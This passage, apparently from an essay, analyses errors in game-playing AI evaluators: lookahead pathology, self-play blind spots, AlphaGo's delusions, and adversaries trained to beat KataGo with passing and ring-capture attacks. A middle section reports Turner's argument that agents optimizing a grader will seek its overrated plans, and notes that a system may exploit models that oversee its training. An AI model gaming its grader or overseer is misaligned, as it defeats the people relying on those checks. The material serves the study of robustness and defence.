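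A real search keeps returning to lines that look good for the player whose turn it is, rather than averaging leaves at random, so the optimizer's curse returns at every level. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, mentions that its author had independently studied the same bias in decision trees that alternate between maximizing and averaging.

In a two-player game, the opponent's choices bias the score in the opposite direction. Suppose Black has ten equally good moves in an even position, and the evaluator's errors are independent with σ = 0.1. If Black looks one move ahead and takes the maximum, the score is about +0.15. If Black also considers ten White replies to each move and assumes that White picks the one with the lowest score for Black, the score is about −0.07, because White's choices favor positions that the evaluator underrates for Black. Monte Carlo tree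 search averages leaf scores instead of taking strict maximums and minimums, so both biases should be smaller. But White's replies can expose a mistake only if the evaluator scores some of the resulting positions correctly. If it misjudges the same group of stones after every reply, looking at the replies doesn't help.

### Lookahead pathology

In some games, looking further ahead makes a program play worse on average, an effect that became known as lookahead pathology. Researchers including Don Beal, Dana Nau and Judea Pearl found it in the early 1980s while studying minimax search, which assumes that each side picks the move with the best score for itself. They worked with artificial games in which the values of the final positions were independent of one another.

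Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, summarize a later explanation by Nau and colleagues, in which pathology is worst when there are many moves per position, neighboring positions have unrelated values, and the evaluator can give only a few different scores. Nau and colleagues found pathology in certain parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah, but it wasn't widespread in real games.

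Nguyen and Ramanujan then looked for it in Monte Carlo tree search. They generated artificial games in which every position is a win for one side. When the player to move can win, at least one move keeps the win, and each of the other moves gives it up with a probability they call the critical rate. At a critical rate of 0 no move is a mistake, and at 1 only one move is correct.

The experiments used 500 generated games for each setting and compared the accuracy of the first move after 10 search iterations with its accuracy after up to 100,000. The evaluator's scores imitated those of the chess engine Stockfish. At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse decisions at every setting tested. At 0.9 this happened mainly with many moves per position and heavy exploration, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared.

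They also proved that pathology can occur at a critical rate of 1 with a perfect evaluator, if the search explores heavily enough. In that case the evaluator's errors can't be the cause. Take a game with two moves per position, and compare the positions below the winning first move with those below the losing one:

| Moves after the first | Wins below the winning move | Wins below the losing move |
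|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |

The gap halves with each further move. A search that visits all these positions evenly and averages their scores therefore gets worse at distinguishing the two first moves as it looks further ahead, even though every score is correct. The averages include many blunders that neither player would make.

Strong Go programs are much less exposed to this, because the policy and the running averages concentrate their visits on good moves. The proof requires an exploration constant of more than 16,000 for a search of 1,600 simulations, and AlphaGo used 5. The search in the proof calculates the exploration bonus differently from AlphaGo's, and Nguyen and Ramanujan saw pathology at much lower constants than the proof requires, but the difference is still very large. Longer searches also made AlphaZero much stronger.

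A high critical rate isn't enough to cause pathology in practice. Nguyen and Ramanujan used Stockfish's judgments to estimate that 40–50% of the chess positions they sampled had critical rates above 0.9, yet chess programs generally benefit from deeper search. Their study leaves open whether Monte Carlo tree search is ever pathological in a real game. In Go, errors shared by many leaves seem to be the more important limit on what search can correct. Even when KataGo searches deeply, it can lose to an opponent trained to exploit it.

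### Agents that optimize a grader

The optimizer's curse involves a chooser who would rather avoid the evaluator's errors. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that some agents would have a reason to look for them. The argument appears in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022) and concerns designs in which an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. It has four premises:

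1. The actor's only aim is to find the plan that the grader scores highest.
2. The grader greatly overrates some plans, because nobody can build one that is accurate on every possible plan.
3. Some of these overrated plans score higher than any plan that is really good.
4. The actor is capable enough to find them.

The actor will therefore choose a plan that exploits the grader. If the designers wanted diamonds and built a grader to predict how many diamonds a plan would produce, they would get an actor that pursues high predictions. A more capable actor would make this worse.

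Turner illustrates the argument with a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. One version of the child cares about working hard, while the other cares only about plans that his mother would rate as working hard. At first both behave well. Then the second child notices that his mother is attracted to the gym teacher and that plans involving the teacher get better ratings. Eventually he finds that drawing certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilting his head at 63 degrees would get a rating of 10 million, compared with 8 or 9 for good behavior.

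The first premise limits the argument to actors whose main or only aim is to increase the score. Turner later clarified that someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day and picks the one that sounds most fun isn't optimizing a grader in this sense. A Go program comes close to having that aim only during a single search, since its training rewards winning.

Several replies accept that graders can be exploited but doubt that designers can avoid using them. One commenter argued that if planning is useful, people will build systems that search for high-scoring plans, and researchers will need to make those systems safe. Another, Wei Dai, added that an AI that doesn't search for the highest score might lose out to one that does. Turner answered that he objects to searching all possible plans for the highest score. He called such a search wasteful because the agent has to protect its evaluations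 from its own search, and argued that a sensible agent would consider a few promising plans and avoid lines of thought likely to mislead it.

Wei Dai was not fully convinced, since people consider few plans and still talk themselves into destructive ideologies. Turner conceded this was some evidence that dangerous ideas are more common than the essay had assumed. They disagreed partly about how common badly overrated plans are among those an agent would naturally consider, and neither offered a measurement.

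Other replies attack the second and fourth premises. A grader only has to be accurate on the plans that this particular actor can find, not on every conceivable plan. One commenter suggested training several different graders and looking for plans that all of them rate well, but suspected that a superintelligent actor could still fool them. How much this helps depends on how much the graders' mistakes overlap, as with the two estimators in double Q-learning. Turner objected that using several graders still sets one part of the system to trick another.

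Another suggestion was to sample from plausible plans instead of taking the highest-scoring one. A commenter gave the example of using the language model GPT-3 to produce a 600-token essay praising a company. Sampling from the model would probably give a reasonable essay, whereas searching for the highest-scoring text might give the word "good" repeated 600 times. The commenter didn't report testing this, but the example illustrates how a system can produce sensible results in normal use and nonsense under a strong search. However, a system that stays close to plausible plans may miss unusual plans that are really better.

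It is also unclear whether Turner's alternative, an agent that cares about diamonds directly, escapes the problem. Training could instill a slightly wrong idea of what a diamond is, and the agent might then stockpile clear quartz. Turner answers that an agent can have imperfect values without trying to exploit the imperfections. This is plausible when the differences in values are small, but it doesn't explain how to keep them small.

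The argument is strongest where the grader's score is itself the reward, because training then makes the first premise true. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR AI, makes a similar point about models that help to train or oversee a main system. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper that provides its training signal than one whose output has little to do with the main system's training. The risk also rises as the main system becomes more capable. Experiments with language models have measured this kind of over-optimization directly.

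## Errors that self-play leaves uncorrected

A program that picks its highest-rated move will often pick an overrated one, but self-play helps correct this error. The program plays the move, loses more often than it predicted, and learns to rate the move lower. An underrated move gets no such correction, because the program doesn't play it.

### Overrated and underrated moves

Suppose a program can choose between two moves in a position and always plays the one it rates higher. Each rating is an estimated chance of winning, and the program gives the initial rating the same weight as the results of ten games.

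| | Initial rating | Real chance of winning | Average rating after 20 games | Average rating after 90 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Move B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A's rating falls toward 0.40 and stays there because that is its real value. That is still above B's rating, so the program never plays B, and it wins 40% of its games from this position when it could win 60% by playing B. Its forecasts look accurate because it only tests them in games where it played A.

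Self-play tends to correct an underrated move only once the alternatives look even worse. If A really won only 20% of games, its rating would eventually drop below B's 0.30, and the program would switch to B and learn that it was good.

A real program has two other ways to correct B's rating. Its network may learn from similar positions, and its search examines moves that the program doesn't play. AlphaGo Zero's exploration noise helps the search do this. On the scale from −1 to +1, A's corrected rating is −0.2 and B's is −0.4. Suppose c is 1 in the search formula, the policy gives B a probability of 0.02, and every position below a move gets the same rating as the move itself. A search of 1,600 simulations visits B 3 times. If the noise raises B's probability to 0.10, the search visits it 17 times.

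In the first 30 moves of a training game, AlphaGo Zero chose moves partly at random, so 17 search visits would give move B about a 1% chance of being played. After those 30 moves, B could be played only if the search found a good continuation from it.

Noise helps much less when a plan needs several unlikely moves in a row. If a plan needs three such moves and the program plays each with a probability of 1%, the whole plan appears once in a million tries. The odds are better if the search finds the second and third moves after the first has been played.

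### Refutations that neither player finds

Losing games corrects an overrated position only if the opponent finds the reply that exposes its weakness. In self-play, the opponent uses the same network, so it may rarely play that reply. Suppose the program estimates a 70% chance of winning from a position, and this is accurate unless the opponent plays one particular reply, which always beats the program. If the opponent finds that reply in 2% of games, the program wins 0.98 × 0.7 = 68.6% of the time. Training therefore barely changes the estimate, but an outside player who knows the reply will win every game from that position.

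Both players in self-play use the same network, so the opponent underrates the move that would exploit an error. If the network wrongly scores a group of stones as safe, the owner sees no need to defend the group and the attacker sees no point in attacking it. Neither player's results then reveal the mistake.

Playing against earlier versions of the program, as AlphaGo did in 2016, helps if one of them played the refutation and the current version no longer does. If a fifth of the games are against old versions that play the refutation half the time, the program's win rate in the example drops to about 62%, so there are more losses to train on. Old versions don't help if none of them ever found the refutation.

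### AlphaGo's delusions

Before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in March 2016, its developers knew that it sometimes badly misjudged a position for tens of moves, an error they called a delusion. David Silver, the lead researcher, recalled in the *David Silver* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast that delusions appeared in about one game in five. AlphaGo seemed far stronger than any human except when it had a delusion, when it seemed far weaker, so he predicted that it would win 4–1. If each game independently had a one-in-five chance of a delusion, exactly one of the five games would contain one 41% of the time, and none would 33% of the time.

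AlphaGo won the match 4–1, losing the fourth game. Lee, playing White, was behind in that game when he placed a stone in the middle of Black's position at move 78, and AlphaGo answered with a mistake. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo "thought" it was doing well until move 87. He clarified that he meant the output of the value network, which was around 70% at move 79 and fell sharply at move 87, according to WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016). AlphaGo eventually resigned.

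Move 78 probably doesn't work, because Go players later found a reply that keeps Black ahead. It may still have been Lee's best practical chance because it led to the most complicated position, as the strong amateur Solomon argued in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*. If Black was still winning after move 78, a 70% estimate may have been reasonable. The serious error would then be AlphaGo's evaluation of the positions after its own reply.

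Aja Huang of the AlphaGo team discussed the game in a talk at Leiden University that June. The forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, started by wineandgolover, includes another member's notes on the talk. On a slide, Huang asked whether the error occurred because the correct answer was too deep in the search tree or because the value network had seen too few similar positions in training. He said the latest version answered move 78 correctly, and the note-taker had the impression that this was mostly due to more training. Someone in the audience asked how many other holes like this one the network had, which is harder to answer because fixing one position reveals little about the others.

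Silver later gave a partial answer in Communications of the ACM's *Playing With, and Against, Computers*. He says the team had collected 100 positions that produced delusions, and that AlphaZero came to judge all of them correctly without special training for them. When the team restarted training from new random weights, the program corrected the same delusions in roughly the same order. This is good evidence that longer self-play can remove such errors.

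Getting all 100 positions right is weaker evidence about the errors that remain. Developers can only collect the delusions they notice, and AlphaZero's own delusions might involve other positions. Even if the 100 positions were a random sample of some larger class, a program that misjudged 3% of that class would still get all 100 right about 5% of the time.

Silver agreed on the podcast that correcting one error can open up others. He argued that self-play still makes progress, because a program that could store every position in a table would eventually reach perfect play. That guarantee doesn't carry over to neural networks. He also predicted that AlphaZero, rerun with much more computing power, would beat its predecessor 100–0, and that this could be repeated for decades. Such a score would show that the program had become much stronger, but the two versions could still share a blind spot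 that neither exploits.

The fifth game showed how hard it is to recognize a delusion from outside. AlphaGo made an early move that looked like a mistake, according to *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016). Silver said the team became convinced that AlphaGo was misjudging the position again, and realized only in the last few moves that it was winning.

### Rare patterns with a known answer

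Nobody can calculate the true value of a typical full-board position, but some local fights have provable answers. In the *ishinoshita* problem described earlier, the network's two values (0.99 for White, then −0.61 for Black) both wrongly indicate that White is winning. Because they are consistent with each other, comparing the values of neighboring positions would be a poor way to find this error.

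The network in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* was small and trained only on problems about saving or killing groups, so a full Go program may not make the same mistakes. It made a similar mistake in a problem where White has to sacrifice three stones. After White's correct first move, it gave a value of 0.99 for Black, which search eventually lowered to −0.95.

Search can correct even a very confident error, but this may take a long time. The *ishinoshita* problem took 522,342 search nodes with a standard table of positions, and 46,557 with a table that reused local patterns. Both are far more than the 1,600 simulations per move in AlphaGo Zero's training games. The study suggests adding training examples of rare patterns, which would help with patterns people already know about.

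### Measuring play against an oracle

Researchers can measure these errors more fully in games where an oracle gives the exact value of every position. One of the simplest is Nim, in which players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player can find a winning move by writing the heap sizes in binary and counting the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, the player can win by making every count even.

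Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim and tested whether its value network could distinguish won positions from lost ones. The network was correct about 90% of the time with five heaps, a little over 60% with six, and no more often than chance with seven. Yet even with seven heaps, the program's Elo rating against its own earlier versions rose for much of the training. A program can therefore improve in self-play even when its evaluator is almost useless on most positions.

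In Nim with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 (0001, 0011, 0101, 0101 and 1001 in binary), the only winning move is to take 7 from the last heap, leaving 2 (0010). The policy instead gave taking 8 a probability of 97.4%. Based on the visit shares Zhou and Riis report, the search visited the winning move only once in its first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in 4.2 million.

The paper attributes the error to the policy, because the value network correctly rated taking 8 as losing. But the value network was almost certainly wrong about taking 7. The other leading moves all looked bad, so if it had given taking 7 a high value even once, the search would have returned to that move immediately.

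Part of the problem is that Nim is hard for neural networks to learn. Removing one counter can turn a win into a loss, so positions that look alike can have unrelated values. When Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with lookup tables in the five-heap game, the program chose correct moves in around 80% of positions, about twice as often as with the networks. In a variant where each player owns separate heaps and doesn't need binary counting, the network learned good play within ten rounds of training.

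These controls support their explanation, although the networks were small and the program ran only 50 to 100 simulations per move. The tables gave wrong answers in about a fifth of positions, even though they could have stored every answer. Accuracy was rising as training covered more positions, so longer training might have corrected some of these errors.

Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which gets the best possible result from the starting position, from an expert, which finds the best move in every legal position. Self-play from the usual starting position mainly trains champions. In Nim with one heap of 2 and a hundred heaps of 1, for example, the first player wins by taking the whole heap of 2, after which every move removes a heap of 1. A program can become a champion by memorizing that first move, but to be an expert it must be able to tell whether the number of heaps is odd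 or even.

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, tested the same difference in Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, a player picks a square on a rectangular board and removes it along with every square below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses. Square boards have a simple winning strategy, which is to leave only the top row and left column, then copy each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. The program played perfectly in sample games on 9 × 9 and 10 × 10 boards, but not on non-square boards.

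The team also trained a version with help from an oracle. It added a term to the training loss:

extra loss = −λ × Σ q(a) log p(a)

where p is the policy, λ sets how much the term counts, and q puts nearly all its weight on the oracle's best moves. This pushes the policy toward those moves. Self-play, the search and the rule for setting the evaluator's targets stayed the same.

| Game and training | Moves matching the oracle | Games with no mistakes | Correct in random positions |
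|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, self-play only | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four, with oracle | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp 9 × 10, self-play only | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp 9 × 10, with oracle | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp 10 × 11, self-play only | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp 10 × 11, with oracle | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |

The perfect score on 10 × 11 Chomp is based on 793 moves, all by the first player, because the second player was always in a lost position, where no move is best. The program could answer its own replies perfectly, but it still chose wrongly in 6 of 35 random positions, which makes it a champion but not an expert in Zhou and Riis's terms.

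The Connect Four results look worse than they are. The oracle accepts only the fastest win or the slowest loss, so it counts a slower winning move as a mistake, although AlphaZero gets no reward for speed. Games also lasted about 36 moves, so even at 84.9% accuracy per move, only about one game in 360 would be perfect if mistakes were independent. Some errors did matter, though. With self-play only, the first mismatch with the oracle came within the first two moves on average, and the first player can force a win only by opening in the center column.

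Each Chomp program trained on only 7,000 self-play games and each Connect Four program on 14,000, compared with 4.9 million for AlphaGo Zero. The results show how far a program can be from perfect play while it is still learning, but not how many errors would remain after a long run.

### Whether the policy or the evaluator is at fault

The policy seems to have been the source of the errors in Kong and colleagues' experiments, since teaching it the best moves was enough to produce perfect games on the larger Chomp board. But better moves also change which games the evaluator learns from, so its value estimates may have improved too. The team checked the program's moves against the oracle but didn't report the same test for its value estimates.

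In self-play, a player sometimes won from a position that was lost under perfect play. Each such win trains the evaluator toward +1 where v\*, the value under perfect play, is −1. With self-play only, this happened in 14.4% of lost positions in Connect Four and 4.3% on the 10 × 11 Chomp board. Teaching the policy eliminated these wins on 10 × 11 Chomp, but raised their rate to 17.4% in Connect Four and from 3.1% to 14.0% on 9 × 10 Chomp.

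A better policy can give the evaluator worse targets, probably in part because a single late blunder reverses the result for every earlier position in the game. If the winning side plays a dozen correct moves and then blunders, the opponent's positions during those moves all get the wrong label.

In the five-heap Nim experiment, the policy network also looks worse than the value network. The lookup table was about twice as accurate as the policy network but no more accurate than the value network. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a value network only has to choose between a win and a loss, while a policy network has to choose one move from as many as 25.

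By contrast, Zhou and Riis describe a chess position in which Leela Chess Zero's policy ranked the winning move second, but its evaluator underrated it. The program could force checkmate in five moves but failed to find the sequence after searching more than a million nodes. The policy gave the correct first move a probability of 16.5%, but the value head rated the resulting position at 0.27, slightly below the 0.29 it gave the policy's top choice.

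The two kinds of error can also reinforce each other. If the policy never suggests a move, the program gets no results that could correct the evaluator's rating of it. If the evaluator rates the move badly, the search gives it few visits, and the policy learns to suggest it even less. Oracle training interrupts this cycle by giving the policy information from outside both networks.

### Cycles and mediocre stable states

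Self-play can also lead to cycling, in which each new version beats the last without the program getting better overall. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. A program that only has to beat its latest version can go from B to A to C and back to B. If each new version wins 60% of its games against the last, the Elo gains add up to about 210 points per cycle, although the program has ended up where it started.

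Playing against old opponents directly remedies this cycling. A version of C that has to play both A and B gains nothing overall, because it beats one and loses to the other. *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (Pollack and Blair, 1998) suggests that cycles can also be useful, because the instability may stop a group of weak players from becoming permanent.

A group of players can settle into a mediocre stable state, in which training stops improving them although much better play is possible, because each does well enough against the others. Blair and Pollack, in *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?*, describe how this can happen. Players who become good at one style of game gain by steering toward it, which gives them more practice at that style and less at everything else. They may look strong against each other but remain easy to beat elsewhere.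 Blair and Pollack call this collusion, although no player intends it. Other forms of collusion include drawing every game and taking turns to give away easy wins.

Backgammon seems unusually resistant to this. The dice push games into positions the players wouldn't choose, draws are impossible, and a lucky roll can reverse the likely result until late in the game. Pollack and Blair tested how much these features help with a very crude learning method. They started with a network whose 3,980 weights were all zero, made a slightly altered copy, and had the two play a few games. If the copy won clearly enough, they moved the original's weights 5% of the way toward the copy's.

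After 100,000 rounds, Pollack and Blair's network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program trained on expert preferences. Tests against its own versions from rounds 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 showed nearly steady improvement and no large cycles. Pollack and Blair also trained networks against fixed opponents of three different strengths. All learned less than a network trained by the same procedure against itself, which always had an opponent at a suitable level.

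Pollack and Blair (1998) concluded that self-play and the nature of backgammon explained much of TD-Gammon's success, and that its temporal-difference learning was not essential. Tesauro (1998) replied in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* that their network was substantially weaker than his own from 1992, possibly because their method missed nonlinear structure in the game. His objection is a good reason not to dismiss temporal-difference learning, but their experiment still shows that self-play in backgammon can work with very little help from the learning method.

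Go has no dice, so self-play varies only through random moves and exploration noise. A fractional komi prevents collusion by draws, but both players can still avoid the same kinds of position.

A more optimistic argument is that cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, become rarer as players get stronger. In 2020 Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues proposed that many real games are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents how many players of similar skill beat one another in cycles. The top is widest in the middle and narrows toward perfect play. The researchers proved that a broad class of games has this structure and found it in samples of players from nine games. On this view, training needs a varied population of opponents mainly to get through the wide middle.

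Cycles in which each player beats the next have to shrink eventually as Go players improve, because nobody can beat a perfect player who starts from a winning position. But a program can be far stronger than any human and still be well below the level where this happens. Testing a sample of players also reveals only the cycles among those players, and ordinary training may never produce a player that exploits a blind spot they share. Wang and colleagues found such an opponent for KataGo by training it solely to exploit KataGo.

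## Opponents trained to exploit KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, solely on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim. Only the adversary learned from these games, whereas in self-play both players learn. The adversary came to win nearly all of them, although human amateurs can beat it.

### How the adversary learns

The adversary can run KataGo's network on any position but has no access to the network's weights. During a game it can only place stones or pass. Its own network starts from random weights and has 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the KataGo network it attacks.

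Training follows AlphaZero's method with two main changes. First, the adversary learns only from positions where it is to move, because learning from KataGo's moves would teach it to imitate KataGo. Second, its search uses the usual selection rule on the adversary's turns but samples moves from KataGo's policy on KataGo's turns.

The adversary's search uses KataGo's policy to predict KataGo's replies, so it can find traps that only KataGo would fall into. Suppose a trap wins for the adversary, a value of 1, unless KataGo plays one rescuing move, which leaves the adversary with a value of −0.8. An ordinary search assumes the opponent will find the rescue, so it values the trap at about −0.8. If KataGo's policy gives the rescue a probability of 2%, the adversary's search values the trap at 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−0.8) ≈ 0.96.

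This model of KataGo is exact when KataGo plays without search, but it underestimates KataGo's strength when KataGo searches. The adversary could instead run KataGo's full search on each of KataGo's turns, but against a victim with 4,096 visits this would take 4,096 times as much computation. Wang and colleagues used the simpler model throughout training.

A network with random weights loses every game against KataGo, so the adversary first trained against early, weak versions of it. When its win rate passed a threshold (at first 50%, later 75%), it moved on to a stronger version, and eventually to versions with more search. It could learn even from lost games, because its network had the same extra outputs as KataGo's, such as the one that predicts which player will own each point.

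### Passing too early

The adversary first learned to get KataGo to pass too early. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search, which plays at about the level of a weak professional. Training this adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The adversary secures one corner and scatters stones through the rest of the board, where KataGo is much stronger. Human players would remove the scattered stones as dead, but Tromp-Taylor scoring leaves them on the board, where they keep the area around them from counting as KataGo's territory. Wang and colleagues' version of the scoring removes such stones only where the surrounding groups would survive even if their owner passed every turn. KataGo passes without capturing the stones, the adversary passes too, and the adversary wins because its corner is worth more than what KataGo has left.

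Wang and colleagues had switched off KataGo's optional features for human-style play, and KataGo had trained on these rules at least as often as on any other variant. Both facts count against the idea that KataGo was following human custom, which some people suspected because it had won these games by human standards.

KataGo passed and lost in 247 of a sample of 250 games. In every game, its value head gave it a more than 99.5% chance of winning after its last move. It also predicted an average lead of 134.5 points for KataGo, which was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. The adversary's network predicted these scores with a typical error of under two points. A small network can therefore judge such positions once it has trained on them, which supports Wang and colleagues' guess that KataGo's self-play games contained nothing similar.

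A little search defeats the passing attack. With 8 visits, KataGo won about 85% of games against the usual version of the adversary. An adversary that modeled KataGo's search exactly still won 88% when KataGo used 8 visits, but only 8% when it used 16. Search probably helps because even a short one can reach the two passes that end the game, and with them the real score.

Wang and colleagues also tried forbidding KataGo to pass until it had no useful moves left, and the adversary then lost every game. But the ban created a new weakness in standoffs called *seki*, where whichever player moves first loses stones, because the modified KataGo couldn't pass when it should.

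### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against KataGo with the ban in place. The new adversary learned to get KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, which it then surrounded and captured. It also worked against ordinary KataGo without the ban:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
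| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already far stronger than any human, and at 10 million it can take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The adversary used 600 visits throughout.

Wang and colleagues estimated that training the adversary took 14% as much compute as training KataGo. A later estimate, which accounted for KataGo's deeper searches in training, was 10%. The adversary played about 1 million training games, compared with KataGo's 57 million.

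In one typical game, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances passed 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began making a small group that a human would consider dead, and KataGo's stones then formed a ring around it. From move 74 the adversary slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move at any time until move 189, and would then have won by a large margin. Wang and colleagues' Go expert thought someone who had played for a few months might have found the saving move.

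In games it lost, KataGo typically predicted victory with over 99% confidence until shortly before the capture, and often until the move before. Its estimate sometimes swung wildly before settling on a loss, while the adversary's forecasts were less confident and changed more slowly. Wang and colleagues scored KataGo's forecasts with the logarithmic loss, which for a lost game is −ln(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of winning. A 50% forecast scores 0.69 and a 99% forecast scores 4.6. In the games KataGo lost, its score stayed well above the self-play level until about 40–50 moves from the end.

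The adversary plays poorly against opponents other than KataGo. An author who was a Go novice beat it by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White. It also played more than 2,300 games against the public on the KGS server, where it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It still modeled its opponents as KataGo in these games, so it might have done somewhat better with an accurate model of them. KataGo beats professionals, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, a cycle that Elo ratings can't represent.

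### Layer 26

To find where the misjudgment arises, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed only in a stone or two, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The best move and the safety of every group stayed the same, and the score changed by a point at most. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently, which suggests that the ring shape itself misleads the network.

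Each layer of this network has 256 channels, each holding one number for every point on the board. In layer 26, a few channels differed sharply between the ring and the broken ring, and two stood out over the whole board. The same channels changed in a later KataGo network that had trained on ring positions. The differences were smaller when the ring was safe anyway, and were not unusual when Wang and colleagues moved a stone in a position whose ring was already broken.

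These controls make it likely that the channels are related to rings, but not that they cause the error. The later network diverged from the older one well before layer 26, especially around layer 21, so layer 26 may only pass on a mistake from earlier layers. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether altering the channels would improve KataGo's evaluation, and they examined only a few positions.

David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggested a possible mechanism. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mostly combines information from neighboring points. Information about a liberty can therefore pass along a chain of stones one layer at a time. If the chain forms a ring, that information can return to where it started, and the network may count the same liberty again. A ring with 5 liberties might then look as safe as a group with 10 or 15.

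### Whether the value estimate or the policy fails

Without search, KataGo takes its moves directly from the policy, without using its value estimate. It lost every game to the cyclic attack this way, so the policy alone is enough to lose. The same is true of the passing attack, where the value estimate was also badly wrong but didn't affect KataGo's moves.

For a search with thousands of visits to fail, the value estimate must be wrong as well as the policy. If the estimate reflected the danger to the ring, the average value of a move that ignored the danger would fall, and the search would shift to a move that saved the ring, even if the policy had given that move a low probability. The value error also gives the policy more influence than usual. When every move seems to win 99% of the time, the values hardly distinguish between them, so the search mostly follows the policy's probabilities.

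Both errors could have the same source, because layer 26 is in the trunk that the policy and value heads share. Wang and colleagues didn't test this directly. A direct test would require correcting one head's output while leaving the other's unchanged.

More search does help KataGo. For each of ten games KataGo lost, Wang and colleagues' Go expert picked the last position from which it could still have won, and the team then had KataGo search those positions with more visits. With the original 1,600 visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten. It chose a winning move in two positions with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000 and eight with 500,000.

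But an adversary trained against deeper searches learns to set deeper traps. When KataGo used 1,600 visits, its decisive mistake came about 6.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 8.4 when it used 10 million. In five positions from games lost at 1 million visits, KataGo still preferred a losing move after a billion visits. Averaging many leaf values doesn't remove an error they share, so the search must get close to the capture before the values change.

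### Other programs and human players

The cyclic adversary won a few percent of its games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, even though its search was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than theirs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and then used it without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was the strongest on KGS at the time, and beat it again after giving it a nine-stone handicap. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, SAI and Tencent's FineArt.

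Pelrine had no access to the programs' networks while playing, so his wins show that an attacker doesn't need to query the victim during the game. He also couldn't have relied on an exact sequence of moves that happened to confuse one network. But he learned the strategy from an adversary that did have access, and human players might never have found it on their own.

### Timbers and colleagues' best response

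A research group led by Finbarr Timbers had developed a similar method, called approximate best response, at about the same time. Its purpose is to estimate a program's exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent would gain against it than perfect play guarantees:

exploitability(p) = (largest average outcome any opponent can get against p) − (value of the game)

If the opponent plays Black and White equally often, perfect play by both sides gives an average outcome of 0, because the same color always wins. An opponent with win rate w therefore shows that exploitability is at least 2w − 1. It could be higher, because a better opponent might exist.

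Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit a private copy of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues report that this opponent won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits, which gives lower bounds on exploitability of 0.80 and 0.30. Wang and colleagues' own cyclic adversary won 97.3% of games against KataGo, which gives a lower bound of 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. Both methods use the victim's policy inside the search and gradually increase the victim's visits during training. The AlphaZero copy's strength is unclear because it had never played humans or KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimate that it was somewhere between about 300th among human players and slightly superhuman, so their attack on KataGo is better evidence that a clearly superhuman program can be highly exploitable.

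### Training on attack positions

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses, including one that KataGo had already adopted. Since December 2022, KataGo had started a small share of its self-play games from positions taken mostly from cyclic attacks, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. This defense worked against the original adversary, which won none of 400 games against a May 2023 network that used search.

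It worked much less well against an adversary that could keep training. The table combines tests by both teams. The compute figures include training any earlier adversary that the new one started from. A GPU-day is one day on an Nvidia V100 processor.

| KataGo network | Adversary's training, in GPU-days | Share of KataGo's training | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
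| June 2022, before the defense | 2,223 | 10% | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | 3,378 | 13% | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 4,476 | 13% | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 3,671 | 9% | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

All four adversaries use rings. The one that beat the May 2024 network makes larger, more oblong rings than the original adversary did. It took only 293 GPU-days beyond the adversary from 2023.

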